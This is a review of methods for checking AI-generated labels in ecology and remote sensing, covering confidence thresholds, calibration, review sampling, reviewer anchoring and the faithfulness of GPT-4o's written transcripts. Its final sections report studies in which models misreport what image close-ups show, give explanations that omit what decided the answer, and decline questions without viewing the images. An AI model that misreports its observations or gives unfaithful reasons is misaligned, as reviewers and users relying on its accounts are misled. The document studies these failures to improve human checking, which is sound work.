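Even if a threshold removes every wrong label, it can bias the results. Suppose foxes pass cameras 100 times in open fields and 100 times in dense forest. In the fields, 90 of the photographs score above the threshold, but in the forest only 60 do because branches hide part of the animal. The accepted labels make foxes look 50% more common in fields. A stricter threshold that keeps 70 photographs from the fields and 30 from the forest would make them look more than twice as common there. If the same share of photographs scored below the threshold in both habitats, discarding them would only make the sample smaller.

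Discarding videos matters most when the target is rare. Downey's *Don't discard that pangolin* describes camera collections with about 200 other videos for each one of a pangolin. Filtering can often remove 80% of the unwanted videos while losing 10 to 20% of the wanted ones. That would cut the unwanted videos from about 200 to about 40 for each original pangolin video. But if the lost pangolin videos come mostly from rainy nights, the remaining ones will give a misleading picture of when pangolins are active.

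An expert can look at the low-scoring images instead of discarding them. Or researchers can keep all the scores and use a statistical model to estimate how much weight to give each one.

### Studying deer with all the scores

Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, did this to study the health of white-tailed deer in North Carolina. Their photographs came from Candid Critters, a project in which volunteers placed cameras in all 100 of the state's counties. Body condition is scored from 1 (very thin) to 5 (plump).

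An AI model trained on 2,869 expert-scored images gave each new image five confidence scores, one for each level of body condition. It scored 104,464 images in about 40 minutes, which the team estimated would have taken people more than five months. The images formed 17,471 sequences, each showing a single deer. Experts had scored only 92 of the images, none of which the model had trained on.

The team's Bayesian model combines prior assumptions with the data to estimate the true condition of each deer, which nobody observes directly. It has three linked parts:

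- **Ecology.** A deer's condition depends on its surroundings and on whether it is a buck in the autumn mating season, or rut.
- **Experts.** An expert usually gives the true condition but sometimes makes a mistake, and experts differ in their habits.
- **AI scores.** Each true condition tends to produce a certain pattern of five scores, with more variation in some images than others, depending on image quality.

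The model estimates how often deer in each condition produce a given pattern of scores, then combines this with how common each condition is in the habitat, instead of treating a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance. If a pattern is three times as likely for a deer in condition 3 as for one in condition 4, and condition 3 is twice as common in that habitat, the odds are six to one in favour of condition 3. An unclear image still contributes to the estimate, but less than a clear one.

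Cohen and colleagues compared this approach with simpler ones on 100 simulated datasets, each with 500 sequences for fitting. The table shows how often each approach detected a weak environmental effect and how often its 95% interval contained the effect's true size.

| Approach | Effect detected | True size in interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top AI label, scores of at least 0.9 | 69% | 81% |
| Top AI label, scores of at least 0.99 | 60% | 84% |
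| Average of expert or AI scores, AI threshold of 0.9 | 79% | 78% |
| Expert scores only, 10% of images | 51% | 93% |
| New model, AI scores only | 94% | 97% |
| New model, AI scores and experts on 10% of images | 98% | 97% |

In the simulation, raising the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 made the weak effect harder to detect, because the loss of data outweighed the gain in label quality. But the new model had an advantage because the simulated data followed its assumptions. The simulation therefore shows how much information a threshold can waste, but not how well the model performs when its assumptions are wrong.

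In the real data, bucks in rut had the best body condition, which makes sense because they gain weight before competing for does. Deer in green, open habitats were also in better condition. A simpler regression with a threshold of 0.9 did not detect this habitat effect, and the threshold discarded 30% of the sequences. The new model also linked better condition to higher deer numbers, although an earlier study of deer shot by hunters found the opposite.

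The habitat result depends on an assumption that 92 expert scores are too few to test. The model allows image quality to change how much the AI scores vary, but not to shift them towards thinner or plumper deer. If the AI overestimates plumpness in bright, open places, the model will attribute the difference to habitat. If the expert scores were split evenly between open and wooded places, each group would have 46. If the AI were right about 70% of the time, its accuracy would have to differ by roughly 19 percentage points between the two groups for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

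Even the 10% option in the simulations had experts score about 240 of 2,400 images, whereas in the real study they scored fewer than one in 1,000. With so few expert scores, the link between AI scores and true condition rests largely on a prior assumption, based on earlier validation of the AI model, that the AI tends to give its highest score to the right condition. The team acknowledges that its approach needs a high proportion of expert scores, though the version without any did almost as well in the simulations.

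The 92 scores are therefore enough for a rough check of the AI overall, but not for a separate check of each habitat or body condition. The rut effect is easier to believe because it is large and biologists expected it. To test the habitat effect, experts could score a few hundred more images, chosen at random from open and wooded places.

### When a multimodal model states its confidence

Large multimodal models can include a confidence score in their answer, as GPT-4o does in Hogan and colleagues' pond system. The model generates this score as text, like the rest of the answer, rather than computing it with a softmax over a fixed list of labels.

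*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on questions about images and videos. Most models were overconfident. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.23 to 0.55 across tests. OpenAI's o3, which could use images in its reasoning, did better, at 0.05 to 0.24.

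The stated confidence of more recent models partly separates their right answers from their wrong ones. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models up to four decades of satellite data for 56 sites and asked about changes on the ground. For the four most accurate models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.76 to 0.84. That is good enough to help decide which answers to check first, but many wrong answers will still have higher confidence than some right ones.

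Models can also decline to answer, which has the same effect as discarding low scores. On questions that required models to recognise and map changes from the images, three of the OpenAI models answered "insufficient evidence" in 46 to 67% of runs, mostly without viewing an image. When they gave another answer, they were right 85 to 98% of the time. But Opus 5.5 consistently gave the right answer to nearly half the questions that GPT-6 Astra declined every time, so a refusal is weak evidence that the images don't contain the answer.

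A model's stated confidence may depend little on its description of the image. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes how to train models to state separate confidence values for what they see and how they reason. It combines the two with a harmonic mean, so 0.3 and 0.9 give 0.45. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested a model trained this way by varying its written description of the image. The model's stated visual confidence barely changed in 70 to 79% of cases, compared with 64 to 73% before the training.

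Other measures of confidence are sometimes better than the confidence a model states. On food photographs with heavy glare, the small model that Ferdous tested had an AUROC of 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for the probabilities it assigned to its words. However, the comparison involves only 13 wrong answers, and many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. Another method is to ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence score. For example, four "fox" answers out of five would give a score of 0.8. *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023) reports better calibration with this method than with conventional classifiers, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will still score 1.

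Training on the task itself can produce very good calibration. *EarthJev* (Benfenati, Rinaldi and Tommasino, 2026) trained several multimodal models on 70,890 questions about land cover in Sentinel-2 images. It measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, not from confidence stated in words. On 36,028 test questions, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.005 to 0.006. Conventional networks trained on the same questions had an ECE of 0.047 to 0.089, perhaps partly because they went through the training data up to 20 times, while the multimodal models went through it once.

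All the images came from ten European countries in 2017 and 2018, and Benfenati and colleagues did not test calibration in other regions or seasons. Accuracy was only about 60% on yes-or-no questions written by another team, many of unfamiliar kinds. An agency that wants to use such a model in the Amazon would still have to check its probabilities against local images.

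## Which labels people check and how checking affects their judgement

An agency that wants to check a model's labels against local images may have a million labels and time to check only ten thousand. Which images it selects determines which errors reviewers can find, and what the screen shows besides the image affects whether they notice those errors.

### Ways of choosing what to check

| What people check | What it is good for | Main drawback |
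| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | Correcting every error the reviewers recognise | Months of work |
| A random part | Measuring the error rate | Most wrong labels stay in place |
| The least certain labels | Finding many errors per hour, retraining the model | Confident mistakes stay in place |
| Rare or consequential labels | Preventing costly false alarms | Rare targets that the model gave a common label stay hidden |
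| One label per unit that the analysis counts | Estimates that depend only on presence | The other labels remain unchecked |

Checking every image is still common with wildlife cameras. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) reports that human review is often the final step before analysis. Software can first remove the blank images, which Washington State University says often make up 60 to 70% of the total, but that still leaves tens of thousands of animal photographs.

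Reviewers can find more errors per photograph by checking only the labels a model is least certain about. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), a model sorted about 150,000 photographs from the Serengeti into those with animals and those without. It deferred to people on the 1,297 photographs whose scores fell in an uncertain range. The model was wrong on 42.3% of those photographs and 2.2% of the rest.

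Most of the errors were nevertheless in photographs outside the uncertain group. If both accuracies are the percentage of images classified correctly, the model made about 550 errors on the uncertain photographs and 3,300 on the rest. Reviewing only the uncertain photographs would therefore have corrected at most about one error in seven.

The team estimates that deferral would cut a month's reviewing from 302 hours to three. It calculated the 302 hours at ten seconds per photograph, although it allows only one second for an easy one. At one second each, checking every photograph would take about 30 hours.

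Uncertainty also doesn't measure how much an error matters. Suppose a check costs €1 of staff time. If a wrongful fine would cost an agency €500, a label with a 1% chance of being wrong is worth checking before the agency issues the fine, because the expected loss is €5. A blurred deer's label isn't worth checking, even with a 40% chance of being wrong, if the mistake would cost the study the equivalent of ten cents. Checking every photograph labelled "tiger" removes false tigers but, as with the solar detections, can't recover tigers the model missed.

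### One confirmation per species, site and week

Many wildlife surveys aim to estimate occupancy, the share of sites where a species is present. A camera can miss an animal that lives nearby, so an occupancy model divides the survey into periods such as weeks and uses repeated detections to estimate how often a species goes unrecorded. If a species has a 50% chance of being photographed in any week at a site where it is present, the chance of missing it four weeks in a row is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If cameras detect it at 47 of 100 sites in four weeks, estimated occupancy is about 0.47 / 0.94, or 50%.

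The calculation uses only whether the species appeared at a site in a given week, so forty photographs of a fox from one camera in one week count the same as one.

Tabak (2026), in *Which camera-trap images to review?*, used this property to work out which images people should check. The study covers four camera surveys, in the United States, South Africa and Malawi, whose images all had labels already. Tabak simulated reviews of only part of each survey and compared the resulting occupancy estimates with those from the full set of labels. The simulations chose capture events (the images from one triggering of a camera) by five different rules:

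- at random
- only events with animals
- spread across cameras
- least certain first
- suggestions that an occupancy model would count, so that reviewers confirm each species at each site in each week

SpeciesNet supplied the suggested labels. The errors below are mean absolute errors, measured against the full review. For example, if occupancy was 0.50 in the full review, an estimate of 0.40 or 0.60 would have an error of 0.10.

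| Approach | Mean absolute error in occupancy |
| --- | --- |
| SpeciesNet alone, where it knew the fauna | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| SpeciesNet alone, Malawi | 0.24 |
| Random review of 25% of images | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Two-step procedure, 15 to 27% of images | 0.04 or less |

Reviewing a random quarter of the images was mostly worse than reviewing none, because the simulation then counted a species as detected only if a reviewer had seen it. A fox in an unreviewed image, for example, did not count. Random sampling is still the right way to measure SpeciesNet's error rate, but it is a slow way to find every species at every site.

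Reviewing the least certain images first did little better than reviewing images at random. Prioritizing uncertain images comes from active learning, in which people label the images a model is least certain about so that it improves fastest. But a blurred photograph of a fox adds nothing to an occupancy estimate if a clear one exists from the same camera and week, and many uncertain images may show no animal. Confirming the suggested labels that affect the estimate came closest to the full review.

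SpeciesNet's suggestions were not enough on their own, because it missed two species altogether, Canada lynx and nyala (an African antelope). Nobody can confirm a lynx that the model never suggests. Tabak's two-step procedure deals with this:

1. Review two capture events from every camera, and train a model on the project's own species.
2. For each species, site and week that nobody has confirmed yet, review the model's most confident suggestion. Retrain the model and repeat.

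In the second step, reviewers confirmed 0.6 to 1.0 new combinations of species, site and week per event until they had confirmed 92 to 98% of the combinations. After that, they confirmed fewer than 0.2 per event. Tabak therefore recommends stopping when a round yields fewer than one new confirmation per five events. At that point the occupancy error was 0.04 or less, even for lynx. A project team can plan to review about 1.5 events for each combination that appears in the first step, or about 3,000 events for 2,000 combinations.

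These results strongly support using the procedure to estimate occupancy, but the stopping rule is based on a drop seen in these same four surveys and needs testing on others. The simulated reviewers also used existing labels, so they never accepted a wrong suggestion that the full review would have rejected.

How much checking this saves depends on what the analysis counts. To count visits by foxes, or find out when they are active, researchers need the labels on all 40 photographs to be right, and confirming one gives little evidence about the other 39. They also can't use the confirmed images to estimate the error rate for the rest, because the procedure picks the most confident suggestions. On a pond map every tile is a separate unit, so one confirmation per unit would mean checking every flagged tile, and the map would still miss any unflagged ponds. The procedure would work for a map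 of which municipalities have at least one fish farm, since each municipality needs only one confirmed farm.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

When a team only needs to know whether a batch of labels is good enough to use, it can use acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection. The team decides in advance how many labels to check and how many errors to tolerate, and reviewers then check a random sample of that size. If they find more errors than the limit, the team rejects the batch and has all of it reviewed or relabelled.

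The simplest plan tolerates no errors. If 1% of the labels in a large batch are wrong, the chance that 300 random checks find no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For a clean sample of any size n, the limit e comes from

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers check a random sample of n labels and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 / n, which is known as the rule of three. The limit is about 10% for a sample of 30 and 0.1% for a sample of 3,000. It rises to about 4.7 / n if the reviewers find one error and 6.3 / n if they find two.

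Rejecting a batch for a single error often means rejecting good batches. With 300 checks, this rule would reject 26% of batches in which only one label in a thousand is wrong. Checking 775 labels and allowing up to three errors gives the same protection against a 1% error rate, but accepts about 99% of those good batches. The extra 475 checks are worthwhile if rejecting a batch means weeks of relabelling.

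A model can pass such a test and still miss rare targets. If 0.1% of tiles have ponds, a program that labels every tile "no pond" would get through 300 random checks without an error 74% of the time. To show that the model misses fewer than about 1% of ponds, reviewers would need to take a random sample of 300 tiles that really have ponds and find that the model flagged all of them.

### How the European Union checks its farmland data

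The European Union pays farmers based on the area they farm. EuroGeographics' *Quality of Sentinel images for CAP monitoring* (2023) reports that authorities used to check about 5% of farmers, using one or two satellite images and visits. Satellites now monitor the declared parcels throughout the year. In Ireland, the system covers about 1.3 million parcels and gives each a green, yellow or red result, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *AMS checking compliance with ACRES actions* (2026).

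*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026) changed the rules for checking this system in January 2026. Every year, each country must recheck whether a representative sample of parcels meets the payment conditions that satellites can monitor. Reviewers use images from the same year or, when needed, visit the parcels. The country reports the errors in hectares and must propose remedies if it finds deficiencies.

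This is random checking, but the regulation sets no number of errors above which a country fails. The checks on the underlying register of parcels do use formal acceptance sampling. The European Commission says these checks began after auditors traced many irregular applications to weak registers, and calls it indefensible that nearly a quarter of parcels could be more than 10% wrong.

*Analysis of the sampling representativeness for the Land Parcel Identification System* (Fasbender, Devos and Lemajic, 2017) describes the procedure, which follows ISO 2859-2, an international standard for acceptance sampling. The Commission's Joint Research Centre bought sharp satellite images of selected zones and kept their locations secret. Each authority then uploaded its complete register, and the centre drew parcels at random within the zones. The target was 500, 800 or 1,250 parcels, depending on the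 size of the register, but the centre drew three times as many to allow for parcels that nobody could inspect.

The European Commission's *LPIS Quality Assurance Framework* (2019) required inspectors to take parcels from this longer list in order and skip one only for a specified reason, such as cloud, flooding or a missing part of the image. They then outlined the farmland afresh and compared the result with the register.

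The secrecy corrected an earlier problem. Until 2014, authorities knew which zones the centre would check, and Fasbender and colleagues worried that some authorities might clean up the records for those zones beforehand. An ecological project has the same problem if the people who train a model know which images will be used to test it.

Parcels in the same zone often share a landscape and a local office, so sampling 500 parcels from a few zones provides less information than sampling 500 scattered across a country. One country with poor results complained that its zone was unrepresentative. Fasbender and colleagues reply that the clustered sample exposed a local failure to update records, which a sample spread over the whole country would have diluted. Their reply justifies using zones to find local failures, but not to estimate a national error rate. The centre later increased the number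 of zones by 15%.

### When reviewers can see the model's answer

All these methods depend on reviewers recognising wrong labels. Tabak's procedure does so especially, because it asks people to confirm the model's most confident suggestion. Suppose a site has bobcats but no lynx, and the model suggests a lynx there in each of ten weeks. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 10% of such suggestions has a 65% chance of accepting at least one, if the mistakes are independent. A standard occupancy model would then treat the site as having lynx. Meliane and colleagues also warn that mistaking one species for another biases occupancy estimates.

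Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an initial suggestion. Bondi and colleagues tested how it affects people's judgement of wildlife images. They showed 198 people recruited online 80 of the uncertain Serengeti photographs and asked whether each one showed an animal. The team chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred to a person, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

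People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The other reported averages imply that they were right about 56% of the time when shown only the model's prediction and 59% when given both the prediction and the deferral message. The team suspects that the deferral message made people concentrate harder, but didn't measure how long they spent on each photograph.

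Wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy more than correct ones raised it. Compared with no message, a correct prediction shown alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. One reason is that people already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so there was less room for improvement. Predictions also swayed people more when they were unsure of their own answer.

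If the same gains and losses applied at other accuracies, showing the prediction would help only when the model was right more than about 63% of the time (8.7 / 13.8). SpeciesNet's labels for common animals would easily exceed that accuracy, but labels that a project selects for review because they are uncertain may not. A project that sends people the images with the least certain labels should therefore tell them that the model's confidence was low and hide its prediction, at least until they have given their own answer.

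Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would hold for other images, tasks or levels of expertise. They gave the same test to two experts who work with Serengeti images. Both did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the rest of the pattern differed.

### What larger experiments add

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, though with tables instead of images. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Everyone saw ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those contained wrong figures.

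Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others and missed more errors, as expected if people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). This suggests that requiring corrections during image review can discourage people from reporting errors, so reviewers should be able to mark a lesion outline as wrong without redrawing it.

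The kind of error had a much larger effect on whether people caught it. They caught 82% of misspelled or made-up figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. A wrong label on an empty image is similarly easy to reject, while telling a lynx from a bobcat takes knowledge that a hurried reviewer may not have.

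People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and neither did a run of three errors at the start.

More than half of the scored figures were wrong, so sceptics may not be the better reviewers where errors are rarer. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct labels, while a more trusting colleague catches 60% and wrongly rejects 20%. If four in seven labels are wrong, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the colleague 69%. If only 5% of labels are wrong, the sceptic is still right 70% of the time, but the colleague is right 79% of the time.

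Ecologists may be harder to sway than people recruited online. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among online workers who labelled ambiguous material with a language model's suggestions, and leaves open whether specialists would resist it better. But Bondi and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which even doctors made less accurate diagnoses when they received incorrect advice.

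Radeta, Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Man and the Machine*, compared experts and non-experts. Their 34 annotators marked whales, dolphins, seals, turtles and seabirds in video that they couldn't pause, some with a model's help and some without. The model's accuracy averaged 71%, ranging from 49% for dolphins to 89% for seabirds.

The model's assistance helped non-experts most, bringing them close to expert level. It was most useful when an animal was only briefly or partly visible. Experts matched or beat the model. Assistance could also lead people to keep marking an animal after it had disappeared.

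In a follow-up with 51,963 images, the team trained new models on the different sets of labels. Models trained on labels that combined experts and AI performed best, apparently because the AI made the experts' start and end times more consistent. The benefit may look larger than it is, because the two researchers who labelled the first model's training images also labelled the test videos. A model that had learned those researchers' labelling habits could help annotators match the reference labels without making their work more accurate.

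None of these experiments measured fatigue. Beck and colleagues' participants spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one, but practice could explain the difference, and a ten-table task can't show how reviewing photographs for six months affects someone.

### Safeguards

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have people label a random subsample blind, without seeing the model's answer. Comparing these labels with those made with suggestions also shows how much the suggestions sway people. If a project randomly assigns 500 images to blind review and another 500 to review with suggestions, reviewers might report foxes in 10% of the first group and 15% of the second. That five-point difference is larger than the margin of error of about four points, so the suggestions are probably changing the answers. Only a better reference, such as a field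 visit or an expert panel, can show which answers are right. Any sample used to estimate an error rate or run an acceptance test should also be reviewed blind.

A project can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by seeding their normal work with labels it knows are wrong and counting how many they reject. If they reject 40 of 50, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67 to 89%. The detection rate can also be used to correct the rule of three, under which the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 / n when n checks find no errors. If reviewers catch only a fraction d of errors, the limit becomes about 3 / (n × d). For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, 300 checks that find none therefore give a limit of 1.7% instead of 1%.

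The seeded errors have to resemble the model's real ones. A project that seeded only obvious mistakes would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors, as the gap between 82% and 31% in Beck and colleagues' experiment shows. Mistakes that an expert panel has already corrected are a good source. Spreading the seeded errors through the working day would also reveal fatigue if reviewers catch fewer in the last hour than in the first. The project must remove the seeded labels before analysis.

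A second reader is most useful for rare or consequential labels, and should see neither the model's answer nor the first reader's. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement can overstate quality when several people have seen the same suggestion. Even an independent second reader may miss what the model and the first reader both missed. In the Serengeti experiment, people working without the model's prediction did worse on the photographs that the model had mislabelled. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends flagging images for further review when annotators disagree, and offering "in-between" labels so that difficult cases can be handled separately.

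Finally, a project should record who confirmed each label and when, what the model had suggested, which model version was used, and whether the reviewer could see the suggestion. The EU requires something similar for farmers' applications, where authorities must be able to tell whether each later change to an application came from a satellite warning, the farmer or another source. For EeLISA's eelgrass scans, such a record would have shown which reference masks began as the model's predictions. A project could also use the record to identify a reviewer who accepts every suggestion, and then recheck only that person's labels.

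## Explanations and written reasoning as grounds for trust

A reviewer who checks a pond label usually sees the image, the label and perhaps a score. Some systems also provide an explanation, which is anything meant to show why the model gave that label. It can be a written account, a heat map laid over the image, or a few similar images with known labels. Explanations would be very useful if they helped reviewers recognise wrong labels without visiting the ponds.

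An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what determined the label. Suppose a model labels a tile "pond" because of the pasture around the water, but its written explanation mentions only the straight banks. That explanation is plausible but not faithful, and an expert who relied on it would not learn that the model will fail where natural lakes also lie in pasture.

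### How AiSciVision labels an image

AiSciVision, the 2024 system built around GPT-4o, produces a written account of each classification, called a transcript. Hogan and colleagues designed it to copy how experts work, by comparing a new image with familiar ones and then inspecting it more closely. It labels an image in five steps:

1. The image encoder CLIP turns every labelled image into a list of numbers.
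2. The system finds the labelled image with the target, and the one without it, whose numbers are most similar to those of the new image.
3. GPT-4o describes both examples, then describes the new image and compares it with them.
4. GPT-4o can use a tool in each of up to four rounds, and gives its current confidence as it goes.
5. It gives a final label, a confidence value and a summary of its reasons.

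For ponds, the tools zoom and pan around the site in Google Maps. For eelgrass and solar panels, they change the image's brightness, contrast or sharpness, or highlight its edges. For all three, GPT-4o can also request a prediction from a supervised model, a small network trained on the numbers CLIP produces for the labelled images.

Ecologists use a web version for pond research. They upload a satellite image, read the transcript next to the retrieved examples, and can then ask questions or point out mistakes in a chat. Hogan and colleagues planned to store these corrections so that the system could retrieve them for later images.

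### Results on ponds, eelgrass and solar panels

Hogan and colleagues used 799 pond images, 9,887 eelgrass images and 11,814 solar images, but tested on only 100 of each to limit the cost of running GPT-4o. The table shows how many of the 100 each method labelled correctly when it could use all the training labels.

| Method | Ponds | Eelgrass disease | Solar panels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three most similar labelled images | 80 | 78 | 95 |
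| Supervised model | 86 | 80 | 99 |
| GPT-4o alone | 85 | 74 | 91 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 85 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-4o with tools | 90 | 77 | 96 |
| AiSciVision (examples and tools) | 92 | 84 | 97 |

The paper's results don't support its claim that AiSciVision is consistently better than the supervised model. The supervised model did better on solar panels, and slightly better on eelgrass when both methods had only a fifth of the labels (82 against 81).

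The pond result is the most promising, but 100 images are too few to be sure of it. The 95% intervals are roughly 85 to 96% for AiSciVision and 78 to 91% for the supervised model. Since both labelled the same images, a paired comparison, which uses only the images that one method got right and the other got wrong, would be more informative. Hogan and colleagues don't report how many of these images favoured each method. If six favoured AiSciVision and none favoured the supervised model, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If ten favoured AiSciVision and four favoured the supervised model, the difference would still be six images, but that figure would rise to about 18%. In this second case, a test would need about 300 images to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

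GPT-4o's answers also vary between runs. The version without examples or tools used no training labels, so its two reported results for each data set are repeats of the same test. They differ by one image for ponds, two for solar panels and three for eelgrass. Some of the smaller differences in the table could therefore be noise.

Even if the pond advantage is real, better reasoning may not be the cause. The supervised model saw one image of each site, while GPT-4o could look at the surroundings and at more detailed images. The supervised model might also have found more ponds with a lower threshold. Judging by the reported precision and recall, 24 of the test images had ponds, of which AiSciVision found 17 and the supervised model 12, but both had an AUROC of 0.93, which means they ranked the images about equally well.

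The comparison with untrained CLIP is even less reliable. CLIP is reported to have been 82% accurate without finding any ponds, but missing all 24 ponds in a set of 100 images would limit its accuracy to 76%. Hogan and colleagues therefore probably tested it on a different sample.

### The argument for transcripts

The paper's case for transcripts doesn't depend only on accuracy. Hogan and colleagues argue that transcripts make the system more transparent and trustworthy because experts can check its reasoning. That argument has three premises:

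1. The transcript gives the real reasons for the label.
2. An expert can judge whether those reasons are good.
3. Judging them helps the expert separate right labels from wrong ones.

Part of a transcript is a log of which tools GPT-4o requested, what they returned and what confidence it gave in each round. The software records the tool results, so GPT-4o can't misreport them in the log. The rest of the transcript is GPT-4o's account of its reasons, which may not be faithful.

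Hogan and colleagues found in the log that, on some eelgrass images, GPT-4o began with the right answer, requested the supervised model's prediction and then switched to the wrong answer. In their example of a diseased leaf, GPT-4o's confidence in disease was 75% after it raised the contrast and 80% after it sharpened the image. The supervised model then gave a probability of 7.13%, and GPT-4o's confidence fell to 40%. With the examples but no tools, GPT-4o had labelled the same leaf correctly. Such switches may be why adding tools to the examples lowered the eelgrass score from 86 to 84, although a difference of two images could also be chance.

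GPT-4o's final summary for this leaf is less informative than the log. In the summary, GPT-4o gave the edge-detection image as another reason to doubt the disease, but its confidence had already fallen to 40% before it saw that image and did not change afterwards. In a solar example, GPT-4o repeated the supervised model's 98.95% in three successive rounds without describing the image. It said in its final summary that the processed images had made the reflections and colour contrast clearer.

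GPT-4o doesn't always follow the supervised model. In one example, the supervised model's prediction was only 26%, but GPT-4o zoomed in, panned towards some rectangular water bodies and correctly labelled the image as a pond with 80% confidence. An expert could check the transcript by looking at the same views.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what determined the answer

One way to test the first premise is to change something in the image and see whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on eight open multimodal models. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object from each photograph, then asked the same question about both versions. For each pair they measured how far the answer probabilities moved:

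shift = ½ × Σ |probability before − probability after|

The sum is over the possible answers. If removing a feed shed lowered the probability of "pond" from 0.9 to 0.5 and raised "no pond" from 0.1 to 0.5, the shift would be 0.4. A faithful explanation should mention the shed, since it evidently mattered.

The size of the shift correlated only weakly with whether the explanation mentioned the object. The correlation averaged 0.20 on one data set and 0.13 on the other when models reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they answered first and explained afterwards. Explanations often left out objects that had a large effect and mentioned objects that had little. The test itself may account for some of the weakness, because a manual check found that about 12% of the edits or their descriptions were wrong.

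A simpler pass-or-fail score was much more favorable, with averages of 0.90 to 0.95. An explanation failed only if removing the object changed the model's answer and the explanation didn't mention the object. Few removals changed the answer, so nearly every explanation passed. A developer who reported only that score could make a system look faithful when it isn't.

Other studies tested whether models use the close-ups they request. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced the close-ups with pieces from elsewhere in the image. This barely changed the accuracy of two open models, but inserting mistakes into the models' written steps reduced it much more. The answers therefore depended mainly on the written steps. *FaithEyes* (2026) also reports that models often answer correctly after zooming in on the wrong place.

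Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, checked what models wrote about the close-ups by giving each model crops with and without the target object. DeepEyes described the target as visible in 98.8% of the crops without it. CodeV described it as missing from 87.9% of the crops that contained it. Both models requested close-ups for over 94% of questions, but zooming improved their accuracy by at most three percentage points.

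The researchers think training leads models to misreport what their close-ups show. If a model can answer most training questions without zooming, it gets rewarded for right answers whether or not it reads the close-up correctly. When the researchers repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without tools on one test rose from 72% to 83%, but the share of crops without the target in which it reported seeing the target rose from 52% to 100%. They then trained a model on questions where the correct close-up improved its answers. It correctly reported whether the target was present in 94.5% of crops, so this misreporting is not inevitable.

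A model can also follow an early mistake in its written reasoning even when the image contradicts it. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false sentence, such as one giving the wrong colour for a wall, at the start of ten open models' reasoning. They used only questions that each model had answered correctly without the sentence. On photographs of everyday scenes, the models then reached the right answer 50% of the time on average, ranging from 16% to 84%. With a harmless sentence in the same place, accuracy was 94%. When the researchers replaced the image with a written description, the models recovered from the false sentence 86% of the time.

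In one sense this supports the first premise, because the written reasoning clearly affected the answer. But it also shows that a model can reach a wrong label by reasoning sensibly from something that isn't in the image. AiSciVision could have this problem, since GPT-4o describes the image before it uses any tools. If it mistakes a shadow for a lesion at that stage, the later rounds may build on the mistake. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Journey Before Destination* that models can also misdescribe an image and still answer correctly.

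Most of this research used open models and everyday photographs, so the percentages don't apply directly to GPT-4o or to ponds. AiSciVision's tools seemed to help on ponds, where they raised the number of correct labels from 85 to 90 when the model had no examples. Still, the studies are good reason not to assume that a transcript is faithful. A team can test its own system by blanking out the feature cited as decisive in a transcript, or by returning a close-up of a different site, and checking whether the label changes.

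### Whether experts can use transcripts to find errors

Experts can check many of the statements in a transcript against the image. If GPT-4o describes a rectangular pond in the lower left corner and there is only forest, the expert will notice. But the reasons GPT-4o gives often come from its instructions. The pond instructions list six features to look for: geometric shapes, water colour, surroundings, location, size and texture. In the published example, GPT-4o's description of the test image has the same six headings in the same order. A salt pan could match most of that list, so a transcript that mistakes one for a pond might be just as convincing as a correct one.

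The third premise matters most to users, but Hogan and colleagues did not test it. They didn't measure whether experts made better decisions with transcripts than without. Pacheco and colleagues also write that transcripts help experts validate the later version for Amazonian ponds, but they give no results on experts' decisions.

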